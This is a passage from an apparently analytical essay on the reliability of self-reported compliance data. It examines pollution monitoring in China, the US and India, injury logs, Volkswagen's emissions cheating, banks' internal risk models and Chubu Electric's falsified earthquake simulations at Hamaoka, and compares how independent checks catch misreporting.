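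The experiment also tested the threat of inspection. The agency sent a random selection of firms a letter announcing more audits. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms expected only a warning the first time they were caught. In the earlier model, a higher q makes little difference if the penalty is close to zero.

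An actual audit had more effect than a self-audit. Among firms audited the year before, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of the others. The reduction was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Even if a firm hides some problems in a self-audit, the process may prompt it to fix others.

### Chinese power stations and a satellite

Continuous monitoring stops a firm from choosing when to sample, but the firm can still tamper with the instrument or leave out readings. Researchers can test for this in China, where 14,410 firms had to upload hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys from the end of 2013. In July 2014, the limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power stations fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted, populous "key regions".

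Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked Chinese coal power plants' readings against sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite picks up every source in an area, so the comparison used only 35 relatively isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

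| Region | Fall in the plants' own readings | Fall in the satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Limit cut to 200 | 28% | 19% |
| Key regions, limit cut to 50 | 40% | None |

(The paper gives the changes in log points, which makes the falls look larger: 32.5, 20.8 and 50.9.)

Outside the key regions, the satellite data support the plants' readings well. The satellite data fell less than the plants' readings, as one would expect if other local sources hadn't changed. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, both fell by about 24%.

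In the key regions, the satellite measurements showed no improvement. Karplus and colleagues think that plants there may have falsified data or left some out. They point to periods of missing data, lasting 19 days on average, in which plants reported trouble with their pollution controls. After these gaps, reported compliance improved substantially in the key regions but hardly changed elsewhere. The penalty for falsifying data had also historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, which gave plants over the limit a reason to lie.

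But the plants can't all have been lying. Reported compliance in the key regions dropped from 100% to about 50% after the deadline, so many plants admitted they weren't complying. Some may have moved production to dirtier units that had no monitor, in which case the readings were accurate but unrepresentative of the plant's total emissions.

The main weakness is that the key-region result rests on only 190 monthly observations, which would be about seven plants at the study's average number of observations per plant. The 95% range for the fall in those plants' own readings is about 4% to 62%. The result is a good reason to inspect the plants, but it doesn't show how many of them falsified data.

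### Stack monitoring under the US Acid Rain Program

US power stations have used the same technology for longer. Since 1995, the Acid Rain Program has capped their total sulphur dioxide emissions and required each plant to surrender one tradable allowance for every ton it emits. Most coal plants measure their emissions with continuous monitors that they run themselves, and a low reading saves them money.

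The federal rules make several kinds of cheating harder. Plants must check the monitor's calibration every day and periodically compare its readings with a separate reference measurement. If the monitor stops working, the plant must fill in the missing hours with substitute values, which become less favourable to the plant as more data go missing. A plant that often switched off its monitor when emissions were high could therefore end up paying for more pollution than it had emitted.

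In 2017, Vitali Fioletov and colleagues found that reported sulphur dioxide emissions from US and Canadian sources agreed very well with satellite readings. Their method works best for large sources and broad areas, so it could miss cheating at a single plant. But if under-reporting on the scale suspected in China's key regions had been common, it would probably have shown up.

### Methane that the official methods miss

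Oil and gas producers leak methane, the main component of natural gas. EPA's national emissions inventory is partly based on company reports, and both the inventory and the reports have relied on rough estimates and expected leak rates, according to Gas Outlook. The usual method is to count each type of equipment and multiply by its average leak rate.

According to LAist, a team led by Evan Sherwin, then at Stanford University, estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced in six US production areas escaped, compared with EPA's estimate of 1.01%. The team combined 986,238 aerial measurements from these areas with ground data. Together, the areas had about half of US onshore oil production and 29% of gas production.

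The MethaneSAT satellite, which failed after 15 months in orbit, found a similar problem in the Permian Basin, the country's largest oil field. An analysis of its data published in February 2026 put the basin's methane emissions at 410 metric tons an hour. EPA's inventory lists 104, according to Gizmodo.

A few very large leaks can produce gaps like these without any dishonesty. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sites each leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other ten each leak 200. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. If engineers measure 30 random sites to estimate the average, they have a 74% chance of missing all ten big leaks (0.99 to the 30th power). They would then estimate the total at 1,000 kilograms an hour, about a third of the real figure, and companies that used their average would unknowingly report too little.

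A scientist who wasn't involved in Sherwin's study told the Associated Press (2024) that most official accounting ignores these "super-emitters". This flaw in the method doesn't entirely excuse the companies. Another outside scientist, Rob Jackson of Stanford, said researchers had been showing for more than a decade that the industry emits far more than it or the government admits. A company that knows this and still chooses not to look for large leaks is at best wilfully ignorant, even if its reports follow the rules.

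In the parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado that Sherwin's team surveyed, its estimates matched EPA's or came in lower, Technology Networks reported. Losses ranged from under 1% at a location in Pennsylvania to nearly 10% in New Mexico, so the threefold gap is an average and a poor guide to any one company. The gap also depends on extrapolating from brief aerial observations to the rest of the year and on comparing six producing areas with a national estimate.

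Companies' honesty would be easier to judge if they reported measurements instead of calculations, as some have started to do. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Wyoming's Greater Green River Basin that compares the measured emissions of one operator, Jonah Energy, with two regional estimates. Jonah Energy commissioned the aircraft measurements behind one of those estimates, so that check isn't fully independent in the sense used here.

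### Toxic releases and nearby air monitors

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public EPA database in which larger US facilities report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s. EPA did little to check that the fall was real. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 2% of EPA's environmental compliance cases in one year involved reporting to the inventory, and those often concerned facilities that had filed nothing.

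The first of two tests in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared facilities' reported air emissions of 12 chemicals with data from more than 5,000 EPA air monitors, matching each monitor with facilities up to 50 kilometres away. When facilities reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. The differences were largest for lead and nitric acid.

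This comparison is fairly imprecise, because a monitor also picks up pollution from sources that don't report. If reporting factories supply 20% of the lead in the local air and cut their emissions by half, the monitor will show a fall of only 10%, even if every factory reported accurately.

### How a digit test works

The second test looked only at the first digit of each reported number. In many data sets whose values range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. This pattern, called Benford's law, predicts that the share of numbers starting with the digit d will be

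log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

That gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2, 7.9% for 5 and 4.6% for 9. Something that grows at a steady rate shows why. It has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that start with 1. People who invent numbers don't usually reproduce this pattern.

Suppose that 200 factories report their emissions of a chemical and 30 of the figures start with 5. Benford's law predicts about 16. A standard way to judge the difference is to subtract the expected share from the actual one, make a small correction for the sample size (1/400 here), and divide by the spread that chance alone would produce:

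z = (0.150 − 0.079 − 0.0025) ÷ √(0.079 × 0.921 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.6.

With nine digits to test, a cautious threshold is about 2.8, so there are too many fives to attribute to chance. But the factories may still be honest, since staff who estimate an emission of 4,700 pounds might round it to 5,000.

The test can also miss substantial under-reporting. If every factory reported exactly half of its true emissions, the digits would still follow Benford's law, because the law holds when every figure is multiplied by the same number. The test is better at spotting invented numbers than consistent under-reporting.

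De Marchi and Hamilton used the air monitors to decide when the first-digit test was appropriate. If low first digits were more common in the measured concentrations of a chemical, they expected the same in the reported emissions. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid failed the test, and they concluded that the plants' estimates were inaccurate. Regulators watch both chemicals closely, so plants had more reason than usual to report low figures.

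It couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. At least some errors with nitric acid went the other way, with firms reporting too much. A review of common reporting mistakes, held in the archive of NACWA, an association of public wastewater agencies, found that firms had reported acids they used to neutralize wastewater as releases, when the correct figure was zero. These mistakes concerned wastewater, not air, so they don't explain the 2006 result, but they show how easily a firm could misunderstand the reporting rules and overstate its releases.

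Later digit tests were more favourable. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found signs that the lead figures had become more accurate over time. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flooding. First-digit shares differed from the predicted shares by about 0.3 percentage points on average, which the paper presents as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. This is mildly reassuring, but the totals combine many chemicals, so a problem with two of them could easily go undetected, and the study didn't compare the reports with any outside measurement.

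### Public air monitors with predictable days off

Pollution data can be distorted even when someone other than the polluter collects it. State and local agencies run most of the monitors used to determine whether an area's outdoor air meets federal standards. If the area fails, the state has to impose costly controls on local industry and may lose federal highway money. So the agencies have their own reasons to prefer low readings, even though they are independent of the factories.

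Many monitors for fine particles have used filters that a technician must collect by hand. To save money, EPA let some of them run only one day in six. In 1993, this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. EPA published the schedule in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored days with the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the federal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Satellite error would not easily explain why the gap depended on how close a county was to the limit.

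Two further checks support this reading. The gap disappeared after a monitor closed permanently, and Zou found no six-day pattern around monitors that ran every day. The satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures particles in the whole column of air instead of at ground level, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

A 7% gap could change the result for an area near the limit. If particles averaged 9.6 micrograms per cubic metre on unmonitored days and were 7% lower on monitored days, the monitor would record about 8.9. The area would appear to meet EPA's 2024 annual standard of 9, although its true average would be about 9.5.

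Factories may have cut production on monitored days. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were especially likely in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity. Local governments seem to have helped, since officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking people to pollute less.

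### Monitors that stop when the air gets worse

When a monitor is meant to run every day, EPA's rules usually allow an agency to miss up to 25% of the scheduled readings. Over a three-month period of about 90 days, the agency could skip the 22 most polluted days without breaking the rules.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, began with a monitor on a fire station in Jersey City, New Jersey. It stopped working for 13 days in September 2013, and during that time officials deliberately caused a huge traffic jam at the nearby George Washington Bridge. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the monitor had stopped three days before the jam began. But its record over seven years was suspicious, because it normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings and that rate dropped by 28 percentage points on days when the city had warned of bad air.

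Mu and colleagues then applied the same test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, some monitors will look suspicious by chance, so they repeated the test on each monitor with randomly chosen warning dates to see how often that happened. They found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already violating a federal standard.

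EPA officials offered the researchers an innocent explanation: agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance when they expect bad air, so that the equipment is ready for it. This is possible, but the maintenance would need to end before the bad air arrived. A monitor that is off on the day of the warning misses that day's pollution whatever the reason, so the annual average comes out too low.

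### A wider check with mixed results

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined the whole particle network. It compared modelled pollution at 1,187 sites on days when monitors were on with days when they were off, between 2014 and 2020. Pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off and about 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. The result for one-day-in-six monitors, which Zou had studied, was inconclusive.

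When the inspector general tested sites individually, 151 of 423 part-time sites had significantly worse air on their days off, compared with 22 of 609 daily ones. At 31 of these 173 sites, the gap was large enough to turn a pass into a fail. The evaluation found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site.

These figures need some caution because the modelled pollution data partly came from ground monitors, so the model had less local information on the days when a monitor was off. Zou avoided this problem by using satellite readings with little processing. EPA's own preliminary check in 2022 found no tendency for the network as a whole to miss high-pollution days, although 79 of 1,343 particle monitors and 36 of 1,536 ozone monitors did miss more data on those days. Most agencies' records may therefore be sound, with the problems concentrated at a minority of sites.

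EPA's routine audits are unlikely to find that minority. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The inspector general estimated that the air agency would submit 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

EPA agreed to stop publishing the schedule widely and to screen monitors regularly against other pollution data. Hiding the schedule makes it harder for a factory to plan around the monitor, but the agency that sends out the technician will still know the date. Screening is more useful against an agency that chooses which days to monitor, because it uses data that the agency can't switch off. The problem should also shrink as agencies replace filters with automatic instruments. The share of particle sites that run part-time fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

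## Do compliance records outside pollution control show the same pattern?

Self-reported pollution figures often looked least reliable where a firm or agency was close to a limit. Injury logs, car emissions tests, banks' risk estimates and a nuclear operator's earthquake calculations have gone wrong in similar ways, although firms have far more room for judgement in some of these fields than in others. Aviation differs because its best-known incident scheme rewards people for reporting their own mistakes.

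### Injury logs

US employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, unless they are in a low-risk industry. They must record any case that leads to lost working days, restricted duties, a transfer, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), uses the figures to decide which dangerous worksites to inspect.

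An employer whose log shows many injuries can also lose contracts and pay more for insurance, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009). Workers may keep quiet about injuries because they fear being fired or losing a reward for a low injury rate.

Much of the discretion over which injuries to record comes from the distinction between first aid and medical treatment. Under OSHA's rules, employers must log a cut that a nurse closes with stitches but not one closed with adhesive strips. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners in GAO's survey reported being pressured to give insufficient treatment so that the employer would not have to record the injury.

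Each year OSHA audited the logs of about 250 of the 130,000 worksites in its high-hazard group, an average of one audit per worksite about every 520 years. Inspectors also looked at logs during ordinary safety inspections. The audits of logs from 2003 to 2005 found them over 90% accurate.

GAO thought the audits might be inadequate. Auditors mainly compared the log with medical files, accident reports and absence records that the employer supplied. They interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, sometimes two and a half years after an injury, when many witnesses had left or forgotten. If a worker never reported an injury, or a nurse treated it as first aid, both the log and the audit could miss it.

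Records from outside the firm, however, suggest that many injuries go unreported. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched injuries that Michigan employers had reported to the national survey, which relies on the same logs, with workers' compensation claims and other state records. They estimated that the survey missed between 61% and 68% of cases from 1999 to 2001. Some of that gap may come from different definitions of a work injury and from errors in matching names. A GAO review from the late 1980s noted that about a quarter of employers in two studies had under-recorded injuries.

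The official injury rate fell from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 4.2 in 2007, and officials often cited this as a success for OSHA. Under-recording would make the percentage fall wrong only if the share of injuries that employers logged had changed between those years. If they had logged half of all injuries in both years, for example, the percentage would still be right. Auditors who rely on an employer's own files would struggle to detect a change in that share.

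### Car emissions tests

Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer tests its emissions and submits the results to EPA, which repeats only some of the tests. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The manufacturer can't sell the model without EPA's certificate, so a failed test can delay or prevent the sale of a product that was expensive to develop.

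The emissions test leaves little to the tester's judgement, but its conditions are predictable. Volkswagen wrote software that recognized a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had generally stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in a California state laboratory. The laboratory had measured accurately, so an audit of its instruments would have found nothing wrong.

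Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and offered a recall. When California retested the repaired cars, their emissions were still too high. Regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the excess emissions, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

Road tests of 15 new diesel models in Europe found nitrogen oxide emissions averaging about seven times the limit. High road emissions do not by themselves prove fraud, and loose test rules explained part of the problem. A manufacturer could tune a car to do well in the laboratory without writing software to detect a test.

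Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. EPA told manufacturers that it would add driving patterns and conditions it chose itself. From September 2017, the European Union required new models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, though at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Since 2020, EU governments have also had to check cars already on the market, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

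### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and then use that estimate to calculate how much capital a loan required. A lower estimate reduced the capital required and let the bank lend more. Supervisors had to approve each model first, but many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

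Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the fact that German banks moved their loan portfolios to the new rules one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its chance of defaulting within the year, while only one bank's estimate determined the capital requirement for its loan.

Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital requirements, which reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

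The lower estimates were also less accurate when compared with actual defaults. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, from about €46 billion to €80 billion. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were risky.

The bias toward low estimates was worst at banks with the most to gain from it, which were those short of capital and those for which lending was a large part of the business. But Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new rules, so banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered old estimates. The gap was wider for loans made after the reform, so the models may have become less reliable once money depended on them, without anyone entering a false figure.

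Evidence from syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower together, suggests the same pattern. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than their partners in the same syndicate. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), found that estimates of default risk for a whole portfolio differed by as much as 1 percentage point.

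Banks can also honestly reach different estimates for the same loan. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the spread of estimates for the same US loans to differences in banks' models and private information, as well as to incentives. Honest disagreement doesn't easily explain why the banks with the least capital give more optimistic estimates.

International regulators agreed in 2017 to limit how much banks can gain from optimistic models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk figure below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The EU began phasing this floor in from 2025, starting at 50%. Regulators also set a higher minimum for default estimates and stopped banks from using the most flexible models for large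 companies. Even with the full floor, a bank in that example whose honest estimate is €90 billion could still save by lowering it to €72.5 billion.

### The earthquake simulations at Hamaoka

In a recent case from Japan, the utility Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka nuclear plant, on a coast where experts expect a very large earthquake. It first had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) about the strongest shaking the reactors might face, a figure that nobody can measure directly and that determines how strong the buildings and pipes must be. Kim reported in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* that the company expected a restart to save about 260 billion yen a year in electricity purchases.

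Engineers estimate the shaking by simulation, and random differences in how a fault breaks produce different seismic waves. Chubu Electric told the NRA that for each scenario it simulated 20 waves and used the one closest to their average as the representative wave. Its staff often departed from this method, according to Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), an interim report to the government. From 2012 or earlier, they generated many sets of 20 waves, for example 100, and chose the set whose representative wave they preferred. From 2018, they sometimes picked the wave they wanted and then chose the other 19 so that it would be closest to the average.

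The NRA could check the 20 waves it received and find that the chosen one was closest to their average, but the deception lay in withholding all the others. Suppose that the representative waves from 100 sets have an average peak acceleration of 1,000 gal (slightly more than the acceleration due to gravity) and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 gal. The weakest of the 100 would typically be about 875 gal, or 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

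In March 2026 the company still couldn't say how much these choices had changed the result, but its account leaves little doubt that staff favoured lower estimates. For some scenarios they loaded every simulated wave into a spreadsheet and kept only those that fitted under a design curve the company had already set. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, guesses that they wanted to avoid greatly exceeding the 1,200 gal horizontal figure behind that curve.

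The more blatant method began after the NRA asked for stricter assumptions in May 2018, including a fault close to the plant. Tighter limits had a similar effect at some Chinese power stations, where reported compliance differed most from satellite data in the regions with the strictest standard.

Several checks failed. Chubu Electric appointed an in-house expert in 2018 to review the technical documents, and from August that year employees repeatedly warned that the documents didn't describe what staff were doing. Senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reported that the NRA broadly approved the earthquake figure in September 2023.

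The NRA began investigating only after a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025, according to Associated Press' *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). That October it requested the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. Those reports contained evidence of the extra sets, and Chubu Electric admitted the problem in December. As in many of the US laboratory cases, the regulator needed an insider's tip to learn of the problem and original records to prove it.

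In March 2026, Chubu Electric confirmed that staff had used one of the two methods in 108 of 225 simulated cases, with another 77 unclear. By September, a committee of outside lawyers had found improper practices in at least 208 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee didn't directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation. But it found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

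Both men resigned, and the company withdrew its applications. *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) put the resulting special loss at around 380 billion yen, or about a year and a half of the savings the company had expected from a restart. In November, Chubu penalized 13 people and asked two employees to resign, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. These heavy consequences came more than a decade after the practice began.

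### Aviation's reward for candour

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA never received the warning.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that failure. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for details before removing anything that would identify them. They then publish the accounts and warn the industry about hazards.

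The FAA, which funds the system, agrees not to use these reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the fine or licence suspension even if it learns of the violation from another source, although it can still record the violation. In the earlier condition for truthful reporting, r is close to zero, so even a small chance of discovery makes reporting worthwhile.

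The reports are useful for explaining how things go wrong. A pilot can describe a confusing chart or a misheard instruction that no instrument would have recorded, and one clear account may be enough to justify fixing the chart. The reports are much less useful for counting incidents, because nobody knows what share of them people report.

NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports. Suppose 1,000 altitude errors happen in one year and pilots report 10% of them. The next year there are only 800 errors, but a publicity campaign raises the reporting rate to 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer errors. Several people may also report the same event, and pilots have most reason to file when they think a controller noticed the mistake.

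An airline regulator can accept this because it can count events using radar data, flight recorders and accident investigations. The scheme would be a poor way to check whether a firm had met a numerical limit. It also excludes deliberate violations, so Volkswagen's engineers could not have used a similar scheme to excuse their software.

### How discretion and money compare

| Field | What the method leaves to the reporter | What rides on the result |
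|---|---|---|
| Injury logs | Whether a case counts, and sometimes how to treat it | Inspections, contracts, insurance costs and workers' rewards |
| Car certification | Little in the test itself, but the manufacturer knows the conditions | Permission to sell a model |
| Bank risk estimates | The design and calibration of the model | Billions of euros in required capital |
| Hamaoka | Which simulations to submit | An expected 260 billion yen a year |
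| Aviation incidents | Whether to report at all, and how to tell it | Protection from a penalty |

Banking provides the best evidence that discretion matters, because the rules came in two versions. In the simpler version, banks estimated only the probability of default. In the advanced version, they also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Behn and colleagues found that the same distortions were much more pronounced under the advanced version. But banks chose which version to apply for, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of bank that wanted more discretion.

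The Volkswagen case shows that removing discretion isn't enough to prevent cheating if the firm knows when and how the test will happen. A strict procedure can even make this kind of cheating easier, because software can recognize a fixed pattern of speeds more easily than ordinary driving.

Discretion also means that a dishonest firm may not need to falsify anything. A laboratory that invents a reading has no worksheet to support it, and Volkswagen had to hide illegal software in millions of cars, but a bank can repeatedly choose the more convenient of two defensible assumptions without creating a false document. Specialized work adds to the problem. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineering professor, told The Japan News that the expertise needed for earthquake calculations may have left Chubu Electric's specialists with too little internal oversight. Much the same could be true of the Boeing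 employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

These cases don't show which field is most dishonest. A missed injury and a low default estimate are different kinds of error, and nobody has a random sample of car makers or nuclear operators to show how typical Volkswagen and Chubu Electric were.

The fields also differ in how soon events expose a wrong figure. A bank's one-year default estimate can be checked against the actual default rate a year later. The earthquake that would test Hamaoka's figure may not come for decades, and by then the regulator's mistake could be irreversible. Until it comes, the NRA can check only the calculation, and for that it needs to see the simulations the company rejected as well as the ones it submitted. The contractor's reports left out the rejected waves, so even Chubu Electric couldn't fully reconstruct how its staff had made their choices.

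## Does it help if someone else chooses, pays or checks the measurer?

Chubu Electric chose which earthquake simulations its regulator saw, much as polluters choose when to sample and whom to hire. A regulator can take away some of that power by choosing and paying the measurer itself. Or it can leave the measuring to the firm and check the results in ways the firm can't predict. A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat combined the two approaches.

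### Auditors who depended on the plants

Gujarat's High Court set up an environmental audit scheme in 1996 because inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

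The scheme had some safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed an inaccurate report. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Audit prices suggested that the regulator was right. Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. For a typical textile plant, three visits and the laboratory work should have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

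### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new arrangement and left the other 240 as they were. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
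- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they had no customers to please.
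- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with backchecks in both groups.

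### What the auditors reported

Under the old arrangement, 56% of readings were within the legal limit in backchecks, but auditors reported almost 85% within it, so they falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. Under the new arrangement, they were 80% less likely to do so, and the gap fell to about 5 percentage points.

The airborne particle readings show how auditors had been misreporting. The table gives the share of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

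| Arrangement | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Backcheck readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

If the cluster just below the limit had come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law required, the backchecks would have shown it too. Instead, they found 59% of the plants under the old arrangement above the particle limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. The new arrangement made auditors much more truthful but didn't end false reporting, since 39% is still far above 14%.

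Advance notice of audits could also explain part of the gap. Auditors arranged their visits beforehand, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly that day and turn them down before the unannounced backcheck. An honest auditor would then seem to have under-reported. But plants in both groups knew the audit dates, so this can't explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new arrangement.

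### The same auditors under two sets of rules

To test whether the new arrangement worked simply by attracting more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. Across all auditors, the difference was 15 points.

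The same certified firms therefore reported different readings depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone might check. This is strong evidence that certification could not make up for their dependence on the plants. Comparing each firm's readings directly with the backchecks gives an estimate in the same direction, but far fewer readings are available for this comparison, so the result could be due to chance.

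### Why nobody knows which part worked

Each plant in the new arrangement got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or backchecks contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test each change separately and still get a clear answer.

They also thought that some parts would have little effect alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Backchecks are a weak threat if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in work. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets plants bargain over the fee, the fee may again fall below the cost of measuring anything.

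Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants. But this wasn't a randomized comparison, and the auditors had also just seen how the researchers scored their first-year readings, which may have made the threat of checks more real. Backchecks also seemed to have some effect of their own, since audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement after a recent backcheck at one of them.

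### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. One common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment. For that measure, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

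The improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. It came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear the regulator's penalties, even when audits were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

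A few extreme readings also affect the size of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants that produced them had long records of violations.

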